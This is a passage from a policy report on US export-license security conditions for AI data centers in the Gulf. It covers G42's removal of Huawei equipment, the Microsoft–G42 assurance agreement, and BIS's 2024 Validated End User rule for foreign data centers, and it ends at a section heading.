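# Security conditions on construction and equipment for US-linked AI data centers in the Gulf

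## How US rules reach a data center in the Gulf

Since 2024 the United States has allowed companies to send advanced AI chips to data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, subject to security conditions. The chips, many of them designed by the US company Nvidia, are used to train and run AI models, and a large data center holds tens of thousands of them. The conditions cover the chips as well as who builds and runs a site, what equipment goes into it, who works there, and which customers may use its computing power. The largest project is the UAE-US AI campus, a planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and operate it with several US companies.

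### Why a chip license can govern a building

The US government has authority over the chips in a data center in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but no general authority over its construction. The chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so they still apply after the chips clear customs. For example, they apply if an Emirati company wants to transfer its servers to another firm in the UAE.

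An export license authorizes only the transaction that the applicant described. Under BIS's *Issuance of licenses*, a section of the EAR, it covers the items, end uses and parties in the application, unless a condition narrows it further. An older official answer, BIS's *Can you provide some examples of conditions that were included on licenses*, explains that if the applicant did not ask for access by nationals of an embargoed country, they may not use the goods, and if it did not ask to resell the goods, nobody may. A license can therefore restrict who works in a server hall even if it doesn't mention staffing.

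According to BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs*, every license also makes the applicant responsible for telling the other parties which conditions apply to them. The license records that BIS granted it in reliance on what the applicant told the agency. When the applicant is an American chip or cloud company, the first duty to know what is happening in Abu Dhabi falls on a firm that US courts can easily reach.

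Foreign companies accept these conditions because they want the hardware. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an early 2025 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Biden administration's reasoning that governments would accept the procedures to get American technology that China could not yet match at scale. CSIS judged that the approach had worked on G42 for the time being, since the company had reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed equipment made by the Chinese manufacturer Huawei to secure Nvidia chips. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes May 2025 BIS guidance under which violators risk civil or criminal enforcement. BIS may also add a foreign party to the Entity List, which imposes special license requirements, even if no export violation has occurred. Washington has the most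 leverage before chips ship, because refusing a delivery is far easier than recovering one.

### One shipment from chipmaker to server hall

Suppose a US server company buys processors from a chipmaker and sells the finished servers to an Emirati cloud company for a data hall outside Abu Dhabi. The exporter first checks the destination's Country Group under the Export Administration Regulations. Group A:5 is among the most favored, while D:5 contains arms-embargoed countries, including China. Until July 2026 the UAE was in D:4, a group that reflects concern about missile technology. D:4 is also one of the groups for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a license to export advanced chips, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS has since moved the UAE to A:5 but still requires a license for advanced chips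 sent there, with exceptions for government agencies and named companies.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a license is required when the recipient, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where the recipient itself is located. The requirement therefore covers the Dubai subsidiary of a Chinese company.

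The exporter must also sort the parties into roles, which BIS defines for license applications:

- The purchaser is the person abroad who contracts to buy the servers. Here it is the cloud company, though it could be a separate firm that pays for them.
- An intermediate consignee takes possession only to get the goods delivered, as a freight forwarder at Dubai airport would.
- The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, in this case the cloud company at its server hall.
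- The end user is the person abroad that "receives and ultimately uses" them. If the cloud company runs the servers itself, it fills this role too. If it hands them to a ministry, the ministry does.

Under the 2026 US exceptions, the ultimate consignee and all end users must have approval, so an approved company cannot receive chips without a license on behalf of an unapproved one.

Cloud customers and construction contractors fit these definitions poorly. A customer who rents computing time over the internet never receives a server and is hard to call an end user under the plain wording. A contractor who lays the cables and installs the cooling neither buys nor uses the chips. To control either group, the US government needs a condition in the license, a commitment in the application, or an agreement with the companies.

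### Who owns and runs what

G42 is the main company on the Emirati side. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the company as effectively under UAE control. But it also has American shareholders. Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake and a board seat in April 2024. The US private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala are also investors, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, but that nothing had been decided.

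Core42 and Khazna do much of G42's work on data centers. Core42, which G42 calls its digital infrastructure arm, provides cloud computing, and Khazna develops the data centers. In March 2025 Khazna (2025) announced that MGX and Silver Lake had become minority shareholders alongside G42, which holds the majority, but it did not give percentages. Older accounts of Khazna's ownership, including the one by CSIS, are out of date. They list G42 with 60 percent and the Emirati state telecom company e& with 40 percent, but e& agreed to sell its whole stake for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

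MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company headed by Sheikh Tahnoon. Mubadala, G42 and a state AI council announced its creation in March 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025) noted that MGX has also invested in OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt section of the campus, is intended for OpenAI. Chavez describes G42 as its reported owner and funder and Khazna as its likely builder, with OpenAI and other US firms expected to run the models and cloud services. MGX has money in both Khazna, the probable builder, and OpenAI, the main user.

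In Microsoft's arrangement, G42 owns and operates the data center, and Microsoft runs its Azure cloud inside it. A contract between the two companies, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, sets security and compliance duties. The US and UAE governments helped draft it.

In Saudi Arabia the central company is Humain. According to Chavez, as of October 2025 the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owned Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired it. Humain planned to run one set of Nvidia-equipped data centers itself, while Amazon's cloud division would operate the servers in another project. BIS faces different problems with an American operator than with a Saudi one, even if the chips are identical.

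### Four risks, and when each one begins

**Physical diversion** means sending chips on to a buyer who could not lawfully get them. The UAE is a busy transshipment hub, and illicit procurement networks could exploit its transport links, according to the Federal Register notice. BIS keeps an export control officer in the country and works with local authorities to combat diversion. The risk starts when the chips leave the factory and lasts as long as they are worth stealing, so it exists even while servers sit in crates at a half-finished site.

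**Remote use** lets a barred customer draw on the computing power of chips that never leave the building, as CSIS pointed out. This risk begins only when the data center opens. Guards and serial-number checks do little to prevent it, so the operator has to know who its customers are and what they are running. In its May 2025 announcement of the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce promised stronger know-your-customer checks and said the computing resources were reserved for US hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud networks) and approved cloud providers.

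**Theft of model weights or data** also becomes possible only once the data center is operating. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. CSIS warned that hosting weights abroad makes theft more likely, particularly if the data center has poor security. According to Chavez, Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" that separates the chips and weights from the rest of the facility, both physically and on the network.

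**Compromised equipment or building work** is the risk that begins with construction. A network switch, security camera or building-control system can give its supplier access to the data center, and an installer can create access by running a cable that isn't on the plans. Most of the equipment and cabling is in place before the first chip arrives. Any resulting data theft or shutdown comes later, and by then an inspector may have to rely on records of who installed what. Chavez expected US licenses for both countries to prohibit Chinese-origin technology and personnel and to require logs, auditability and US inspection rights.

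Ownership is a poor guide to this last risk, because a supplier may not appear on the shareholder register. e& no longer holds shares in Khazna but still supplies connectivity to its data centers. In February 2024, e& agreed in a memorandum to work with Huawei on energy-efficient networks, and the memorandum mentioned data centers. CSIS could not tell from public statements whether that work might affect US-operated sites, and the memorandum is not evidence that Huawei equipment serves Khazna.

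When a campus opens in stages, contractors build new halls while servers run in finished ones. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that building is under way, that the first 500 megawatts are due in 2026 and that the first Nvidia chips have arrived. Even after a hall is finished, repairs and upgrades bring in outside workers and new equipment.

### What the public can know about the conditions

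Most license conditions are unpublished. The earlier Export Administration Act, quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003), required the government to withhold information about license applications unless the Secretary of Commerce found that releasing it was in the national interest. A 2018 statute now gives BIS its main powers, and the Gulf licenses have remained largely unpublished under it. When Chavez reviewed the deals in October 2025, the export licenses for Stargate UAE and the two Saudi projects were not public, and neither was the text of the agreement between Microsoft and G42. He therefore listed the license restrictions he thought likely.

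Published rules are the strongest evidence of what BIS requires, but they deal mainly with who may receive chips and give little detail about the inside of a data center. Official statements are often vaguer. In April 2026 the State Department tied continued Emirati access to "demonstrable security compliance", a phrase that does not specify what the UAE must demonstrate or to whom. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported that the same statement acknowledged progress on G42's Regulated Technology Environment, the company's set of controls for areas that hold US chips, and described it as already operational.

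Companies and the Emirati government say more, but they have an interest in how the controls are judged. G42 described its approval under the July 2026 rule as the result of years of constructive engagement and significant work. The embassy says G42's planned monitoring system, the common operating picture, gives US partners "real-time, verifiable visibility" of American chips in the UAE. On its own page, however, the embassy calls the system a pilot, and in April the State Department had said only that G42 and its partners were exploring it. Such statements are good evidence of what a company has promised but weaker evidence that a control works.

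Anonymous sources supply some of the missing information, as in Bloomberg's report on G42's ownership talks, but readers cannot examine the documents behind them. Independent observation is rarer. A CSIS team toured one G42 and Microsoft data center in late 2024, on a trip the UAE embassy helped arrange. Company representatives told the team that the site's security matched typical US commercial standards, and the team found no evidence to dispute this. The team doubted that commercial-grade security, in the UAE or in the United States, would be enough against state-backed attackers.

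## 2023 to 2024: Removing Huawei equipment and the first chip licenses

The first American condition on G42's data centers concerned Huawei equipment already inside them. Confino (2023) reported in the Fortune article *‘We cannot work with both sides’* that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-center hardware. The US government restricts trade with Huawei, which it believes is closely tied to the Chinese state. Huawei denies such ties. During 2023 and 2024, G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, scrapped their machines and took on Microsoft as a shareholder, and Washington licensed exports of advanced Nvidia chips to the UAE.

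### How Huawei came to supply G42

G42's connection to Huawei predates the company's founding in 2018. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, earlier ran Pegasus, a company within the Emirati cyber-intelligence firm DarkMatter and unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name. In 2017 Pegasus agreed to develop surveillance technology for police forces with Huawei, according to a New York Times investigation, *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023). The Washington Institute, a US think tank, also places the deal just before G42's founding. Huawei was an ordinary choice for a young Abu Dhabi company equipping data centers, since the UAE's telecom networks run on its hardware, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*.

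American intelligence agencies saw the purchases differently. Officials told the Times that Chinese companies, including Huawei, had helped build G42's underlying technology infrastructure. They feared that American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. In 2020 G42 had distributed Covid-19 tests made by the Chinese genomics company BGI, and intelligence reports warned that such dealings could give the Chinese government the genetic data of millions of people. Removing Huawei servers closes one possible way into G42's network, but it does little to stop a company from sharing technology or data by choice.

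A more serious allegation of that second kind surfaced later. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times cited two sources who said US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If the account is accurate, an inspector could have checked every G42 server hall and found nothing wrong.

### The choice of late 2023

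In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised the subject of G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House. CIA director William Burns and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also raised it on trips to the Emirates that year. The Times, citing a dozen people familiar with the discussions, reported that the Americans wanted G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies and had mentioned possible sanctions.

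G42 privately agreed with BIS in 2023 to reduce its presence in China or face potentially punitive measures, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024). In July 2024, Bloomberg (2024) reported that it was still unclear exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets.

G42 describes the change as its own decision. A senior representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in three Chinese technology firms, ByteDance, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. xFusion had been Huawei's server business and Honor its budget phone brand. Talal Al Kaissi, another senior executive, told the Times that G42 had begun talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure. He said that in 2023 it turned to Nvidia and the American chipmaker Cerebras to upgrade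 a supercomputer and move away from a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware." The word "willingly" omits the threat of sanctions, though G42 may well have both feared them and wanted better machines.

The Times published its investigation on November 27, 2023. *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (Gordon, 2023) recounts that two days later Xiao told a conference in Abu Dhabi he had not finished reading the story because "something more important happened." The following week he told the Financial Times that G42 had to choose between American and Chinese partners: "We cannot work with both sides. We can’t." He also gave a commercial reason, that the Chinese companies were not the leaders in AI. Confino described the new policy as a phaseout of hardware purchases from Huawei, which would not require G42 to remove equipment it had already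 installed. Reports of an agreement to remove that equipment came the following April.

On January 3, 2024, Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, urged the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. According to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024), he alleged that G42 worked with China's military and intelligence services and had relationships with blacklisted companies, including Huawei. G42 denied the connections eight days later. In February, Xiao said that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments and so no longer needed a physical presence in China, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024).

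### Microsoft's investment and the assurance agreement

Microsoft announced its $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential infrastructure to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Moving to Azure helped G42 remove Huawei equipment, because software that runs on Azure no longer needs the old servers.

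The New York Times reported that the Biden administration had largely orchestrated the deal. Two months later, the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called it a positive development because it offered Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei (Lim, 2024, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*). Washington wanted to protect its own technology and also wanted Huawei to lose an important customer.

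The unpublished Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement accompanied the investment. In a November 2025 blog post, Microsoft wrote that the agreement holds both companies to US standards or better in these areas:

- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- know-your-customer practices

The list gives the subjects but not the duties. Officials and executives described some of the duties to reporters in spring 2024. The New York Times published several, and others come from a Reuters interview with Smith, carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024).

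| Matter | Reported duty or right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | G42 stops using Huawei telecom equipment | The New York Times |
| Audits | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | The New York Times |
| Transfers | G42 seeks permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times |
| Surveillance | G42 may not use the technology for surveillance | The New York Times |
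| Customers | G42 checks who is using Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Free Malaysia Today |
| Enforcement | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London | Free Malaysia Today |

Neither government is a party to the agreement, despite its name. The two companies promise each other that they will give security assurances to their home governments. At the time, no direct agreement between the United States and the UAE governed the transfer of sensitive technology. Microsoft said that arbitration in London would let it avoid the Emirati courts and seize G42's assets in many countries. That remedy is serious, but as described, Microsoft would have to be the one to accuse G42 of a breach. Microsoft also owns part of G42, has a seat on its board and sells cloud services with it, so it has good reasons to settle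 a problem quietly.

The US government kept control through export licensing. Raimondo told The New York Times that the deal did not give permission to send AI technology, AI models or GPUs (the processors that AI systems run on) to the UAE. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that existing licensing requirements would apply. Smith called the provisions for the Secretary's approval "informal" but added that it was pretty clear whether she approved.

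In May 2024, Smith told Reuters that a second phase might involve exporting model weights, and that the companies had not decided how to protect them. Nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and he thought the promising methods for doing so were at least a year away.

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in May that Congress still had not received a comprehensive briefing from the executive branch. Microsoft later wrote that it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both chambers while drafting the agreement, and had changed it in response. This does not necessarily contradict McCaul, who was referring to a briefing from the administration. By July, McCaul and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor, had asked for a classified briefing and a formal intelligence assessment of G42's ties to China's ruling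 party and military, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024).

### What G42 took out

A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's, which is more than Microsoft invested in G42. But a representative also admitted that a sizable portion of the equipment had lost much of its value by the time it was removed. The figure is therefore probably closer to the equipment's original cost than to its value at removal. Operators replace servers every few years, so some of these machines may have been due for replacement anyway.

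G42 has not published an inventory, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the total was Huawei's, or how it was split among servers, storage and network equipment. The split matters because a network switch handles traffic from many machines, so leaving one in place could be a bigger problem than leaving a server.

Albergotti (2024), writing with Kelsey Warner for the news site Semafor, cites people familiar with the matter who said that every part with ties to China had been removed from older data centers, even parts that were unplugged and out of use. Removing unused parts prevents a technician from plugging a dormant switch back in or using an old part as a spare during a repair. It also makes inspection easier, because anyone who finds a Huawei part knows that something is wrong without having to check whether it was connected.

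The closest thing to independent confirmation comes from Microsoft, whose officials told CSIS that company staff had visited G42 facilities and seen Huawei equipment being removed and discarded. L'Orient Today later repeated this account from CSIS, so there is still only one source. Microsoft's engineers would recognize Huawei hardware, and the company had a strong interest in knowing whether it was gone. But Microsoft also had an interest in Washington believing it was gone, because its chip exports depended on that.

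CSIS found it odd that China did not publicly complain about the removal, because it had retaliated when other countries took similar steps. The study suggested that the two governments might have had a quiet agreement. There are more innocent possible explanations, such as Beijing not wanting to endanger Huawei's larger telecom business in the Emirates. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct.

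### What watching a removal can prove

An observer who watches a crew remove a rack of servers can confirm that those servers have left that room. This shows that the company did more than sign a document, but it is much harder to establish whether the removal was complete.

The number of sites is one difficulty in verifying that Huawei equipment was removed. CSIS cites reports that Khazna had 24 data centers in the UAE, with about 360 megawatts of capacity, and eight more under construction. Public accounts do not specify how many of these sites Microsoft's staff visited, or which ones. To show that no Huawei equipment remained, an auditor would need G42's purchase records, the serial numbers of the scrapped machines and a way to match the two. The auditor would also need to make later visits, because Huawei equipment could be installed again.

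Data centers usually lease their outside connections from telecom operators, and Emirati operators use Huawei equipment. Traffic from a data center with no Chinese hardware may therefore pass through a Huawei router soon after leaving the building. Someone who controls that router could not read well-encrypted traffic, but could still see how much data is moving and cut the connection.

An American-branded server can contain a Chinese-made circuit board, power supply or network module, which a crew looking for Huawei's name will leave in place. Removing hardware also does not undo anything that happened while it was running. If an installer had created a hidden account on another system or copied data years earlier, the removal would not reveal it.

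### Controls at the new sites

G42 did not need to remove Huawei equipment from its newer data centers. Albergotti's sources said the company had built them from the ground up with hardware made exclusively by Western nations, to avoid a Chinese backdoor. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) repeated this a year later, citing the earlier report.

The claim about Western hardware makes sense for a hall full of Nvidia servers only if "Western" is read loosely, to refer to the company whose name is on the product and to include Taiwan and South Korea. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100, the model G42 was ordering in 2024. Much of the H100's memory comes from South Korea. Taiwanese contractors assemble many of the servers in factories across several countries, and the supply chain for circuit boards, fans, cables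 and power supplies depends heavily on China.

A rule about brands still has some use because it keeps out Huawei switches and Chinese-branded cameras, whose makers would also supply the software updates. It does not keep out Chinese components in other brands' equipment, and some of these could do much more harm than others. A fan bracket cannot copy data, but the small controller that lets administrators restart a server remotely has deep access to the machine, and compromised software on it would be very hard to spot. A stronger rule would list the kinds of component that matter and require manufacturers to show where those components came from. G42 may have had such a rule in 2024, but nobody has described one publicly.

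Semafor's sources also said that G42 physically separates the computing equipment from all other systems, including security cameras and cooling. Cameras and cooling controllers are often easier to break into than servers, and an intruder can use them to reach the servers if they share a network. Separation closes that route, but it protects data better than operations, because an attacker who turns off the chillers can still force a shutdown without access to the computing network.

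The computing side used what Semafor called "military-level FIPS 140-2 encryption". FIPS 140-2 is a US federal standard for encryption hardware and software, and civilian agencies use it too. Certification means that a product's cryptography has passed laboratory tests, but it does not cover who holds the keys or how well the building housing the equipment is run.

G42 screened customers, workers and visitors extensively, the sources said, and did not allow Chinese nationals to work at the data centers. It also collected detailed measurements of activity inside them, including changes in computing load that might suggest a customer was training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. These measurements could help with the problem of remote use, but in the arrangement Semafor described, G42 was monitoring its own customers.

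Finally, G42 hired US Defense Department contractors to "red team" its defenses, which means attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses. Firms that do this for the Pentagon are likely to be good at it, but here their client was G42, and neither G42 nor the contractors have released the findings.

### The CSIS visit to a 21-megawatt site

The CSIS group saw some of these arrangements in October 2024, when it toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. Khazna was planning a larger, 100-megawatt data center for Microsoft in the emirate of Ajman.

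CSIS disclosed that its experts arranged some of the trip's meetings through their own contacts and others with help from the UAE embassy in Washington, whose suggestions the group was free to refuse. The UAE government paid for some delegates' travel and accommodation. The research organization RAND paid for its own participants, and CSIS covered the research and writing from its general funds. CSIS also said that the UAE had no input into the text, and the study's criticism of the Emirates in places supports that statement. Still, the hosts knew the visitors were coming, and a tour of one prepared building cannot show how the others operate.

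G42 gave the group documents that listed its controls. Some were ordinary data-center policies on staff, cybersecurity and the security of the grounds. Others came from US export licenses, and these are a rare glimpse of what BIS was asking for:

- restrictions on dealing with Entity List companies
- conformity inspections
- notice to BIS when the company fails to comply
- record keeping
- computer security monitoring

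G42 said it had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures published by the US standards agency NIST. The catalogue has more than a thousand entries, counting enhancements, so the number adopted matters less than which controls G42 chose and how it carries them out. CSIS considered many of the measures on G42's full list standard for commercial data centers and large cloud providers, and could not judge their effect without technical details.

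The group could not fully verify G42's account. It doubted that commercial-grade security was enough, because such measures aim mainly to stop criminals and privacy breaches. It also cited a RAND analysis that found no AI company or cloud provider in the United States or the UAE was yet protecting model weights well enough. By that assessment, the site was about as secure as an American one, but neither was secure enough for the most valuable models.

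A G42 executive told CSIS that compliance had raised the company's costs and was driving customers to competitors with less strict controls. He wanted Washington to apply one standard to companies everywhere. Executives have an obvious motive to make this complaint, but it also suggests that the controls had changed how G42 did business, since rules that were not applied in practice would have cost little.

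### Who received the first licenses

Published accounts of the first approvals differ. On September 13, 2024, Albergotti, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, reported that the United States had approved the sale of Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year. G42 was only beginning to deploy them, and its orders included a sizable number of H100s. After the November election, Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* reported an approval for a Microsoft-operated facility. Two sources described that license, and a third said the government had approved it in September. L'Orient Today puts the approval in December, perhaps because the news came out then.

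The two stories probably describe separate decisions by the government, which approved chips for G42 in the first part of 2024 and issued a license to Microsoft in September. Semafor reported on September 13 that the approval had come "earlier this year," which would be a strange way to describe an approval from the first days of that month. Its 2025 article also says that G42 secured its own export licenses under Biden. A single license is still possible, because G42 and Khazna built data centers that Microsoft then ran, so one source might have named G42 as the recipient and another Microsoft.

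The evidence for Microsoft's licenses is stronger because the company has confirmed them. In its November 2025 post, Microsoft said it was one of the few companies to obtain licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. Those licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there, using a mix of A100s, H100s and newer H200s, and further licenses followed in 2025. Nvidia's published figures put an H100 at roughly three times the speed of an A100 for the arithmetic used in training, so the total is equivalent to about 7,000 H100s. CSIS estimated that a single 30-megawatt data center would hold about 15,000 H100s, so the first exports were small compared with what Microsoft and G42 hoped to build.

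#### What the Microsoft license reportedly required

The license is unpublished, and Microsoft and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the Axios report. Axios's sources said Microsoft had to bar personnel from China and the other Group D:5 countries, and anyone on the Entity List, from the facility. One source said the ban also covered people under Treasury Department sanctions. The license also prohibited using the site and its chips to train models for people from D:5 countries.

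It is hard to say whom the personnel rule covered. Axios explained that the restrictions applied to people physically in China, to the Chinese government and to staff of any organization headquartered in China. These are tests of location and employer. Semafor, by contrast, described a ban at G42's data centers based on nationality. The two tests can give opposite answers:

- A Chinese citizen who lives in Abu Dhabi and works for a French cooling company fails the nationality test. On Axios's explanation of the license, that person might be allowed in.
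- An Indian electrician employed by a Chinese contractor passes the nationality test, but the license would keep that person out.

A site would need to apply both rules to exclude both people. For construction work, checking the employer may matter more, because the contractor decides who is sent and what they install. Besides China, Group D:5 in 2024 included Lebanon, Syria and Sudan, which all have many citizens working in the Gulf, so a ban on everyone from those countries would have affected ordinary hiring.

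The reported ban covered only training, which creates a model, and not inference, which is running a finished model, for example to answer a user's questions. Microsoft and G42 told CSIS that their new data centers were meant for inference. If the reported terms are complete, the license prohibited the use that worried Washington most but placed fewer limits on the chips' main use. Other unpublished conditions may well have covered inference.

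### Lunate, e& and the limits of decoupling

The commitments described so far bound G42. Many of the doubts about them concern companies close to it.

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company, had taken over management of 42XFund, G42's China-focused fund. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the fund had stakes in units of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and the online retailer JD.com. This seems to conflict with the fund's statement to the Financial Times in February that it had divested from all its investments in China. Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon. His private firm, Royal Group, owns most of International Holding Company and is also G42's parent. G42 could truthfully say that it no longer managed the Chinese assets, even though its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, still oversaw them.

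CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. Bloomberg reported that some at the Pentagon doubted G42 would fully separate from China. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not respond, and Lunate declined to comment.

The transfer is weak evidence about the security of G42's data centers, because shares in ByteDance do not give anyone access to a server hall. It is more relevant to how the promises work, since a commitment by one company does not bind its sister companies, and in Abu Dhabi a single powerful chairman can move assets between them. Equipment, staff or contracts could be moved the same way unless the license conditions cover the wider group.

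The state telecom company e& raises a more practical concern because it operates networks. Its deals with Huawei didn't break any promise by G42, but they show that an American company could replace Huawei at G42 and still find Huawei's equipment in a neighboring network. In March 2022, e& and Huawei launched a platform that brings cloud computing closer to mobile users, months after e& had launched a similar one with Microsoft. Its February 2024 memorandum with Huawei came while G42 was cutting its Chinese ties, and that October it announced a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

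Emirati officials said they had never meant to break with China altogether. One told CSIS that decoupling was the right word for sensitive technology, and that "in that isolated part of our economy, it must be done." A government strategist called complete decoupling "anathema" to the country's policymakers. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and the Emirati government put the two countries' non-oil trade at $82 billion in 2023. CSIS accepted that a full break was unrealistic and noted that the United States also trades heavily with China while restricting particular technologies.

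The reply is partly reasonable, but it depends on a clear boundary between AI and other technology. A 5G network carries an AI data center's traffic, and a cloud platform may run both AI and payroll software. CSIS could not determine whether the promised separation extended to 5G and other advanced technology. Even the commitment on AI was inconsistent. In June 2024 the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, predicted "complete alignment" with the United States on AI. The House select committee noted that at about the same time the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, traveled to China and described AI as an area for closer cooperation.

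US policy caused some of the uncertainty. One Emirati official told CSIS that US export controls were clear about individual companies but not about what a whole country had to do to earn better treatment. He said his government would hesitate to separate further from China until the United States explained this. Emirati officials saw more promise in the new Validated End User program, which would at least set written requirements for data centers.

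## September 2024 to May 2025: Written US standards for foreign data centers

On September 30, 2024, BIS announced that it was opening its Validated End User program to data centers abroad. Under the program, BIS vets a company once, and suppliers can then ship to it without a license for each order. Until then, the program had covered only companies in China and India. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS promised high standards for physical security and cybersecurity. Emirati officials now had a written list of what an operator should disclose.

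In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule turned that list into detailed requirements and limited how much computing power most countries could import. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

### What an applicant had to disclose

The data-center rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on October 2. It was open to operators in any country for which advanced chips needed a license, except countries in Group D:5. If G42's subsidiary Core42 had wanted approval for a data hall in Abu Dhabi, either Core42 or its chip supplier could have applied.

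Core42's application would have begun by describing its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, along with any business or corporate relationship with a government or military organization. This covered all governments, so Core42 would have had to explain its ties to the Emirati state, including Sheikh Tahnoon's government post. It would also have listed its dealings with companies on the Entity List. The rule set no ownership threshold for disqualifying an applicant and left the judgment to officials.

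Core42 would also have specified each controlled item, including the chips, explained why the data center needed it, and given the street address where it would be used. Approval covered particular sites, so the company could not move servers to another building unless BIS had also approved it to use that building.

For each site, the applicant described its physical security, such as guards and round-the-clock monitoring, and its rules on which employees could enter the halls or log in to the machines. A separate information security plan covered several subjects:

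- cybersecurity, activity logs and the handling of incidents
- personnel security
- the standard settings of the cloud service, and how it identified its tenants
- how much computing power each end use required

The last item could help BIS detect remote misuse. An official could compare a customer's use with the plan and notice, for example, that a customer who said it was running a hospital chatbot had occupied thousands of chips for months. The applicant also had to list current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it.

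The applicant explained its network design, named its network service providers and described how it would keep Chinese equipment out. Someone with authority to bind the company signed a statement accepting on-site reviews by US officials. The answers counted as continuing representations, so Core42 would have had to report any material change promptly, even while BIS was reviewing the application.

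### Government assurances, inspections and reports

To complete the process, a company needed its national government to approach the Commerce and State Departments and give assurances that the technology would be used safely and securely. US officials would also consider the country's export controls and its adherence to multilateral control agreements. The rule did not specify the wording of an acceptable assurance, so the UAE still had to negotiate one.

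A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided on applications. BIS's *End-User Review Committee Procedures* require a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. The Defense Department, where some officials reportedly had doubts about G42, could therefore have blocked G42's application on its own.

An approved operator would receive a letter listing the permitted items and any conditions. Examples of conditions in the Federal Register notice included inspections by US officials, limits on computing power for countries of concern, and a ban on access by people working for such countries or for Entity List companies. Every six months, the operator would report its inventory of chips, when they arrived and who received them, and how it and each of its customers were using its computing power. BIS could inspect the records on site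 and suspend or revoke the approval.

The rule therefore published the questions but largely let officials decide which answers to require. The letters could also contain conditions that nobody outside the process would see. Conditions tied to particular items would end if those items no longer needed a license for that location.

### How far the first rule reached into construction

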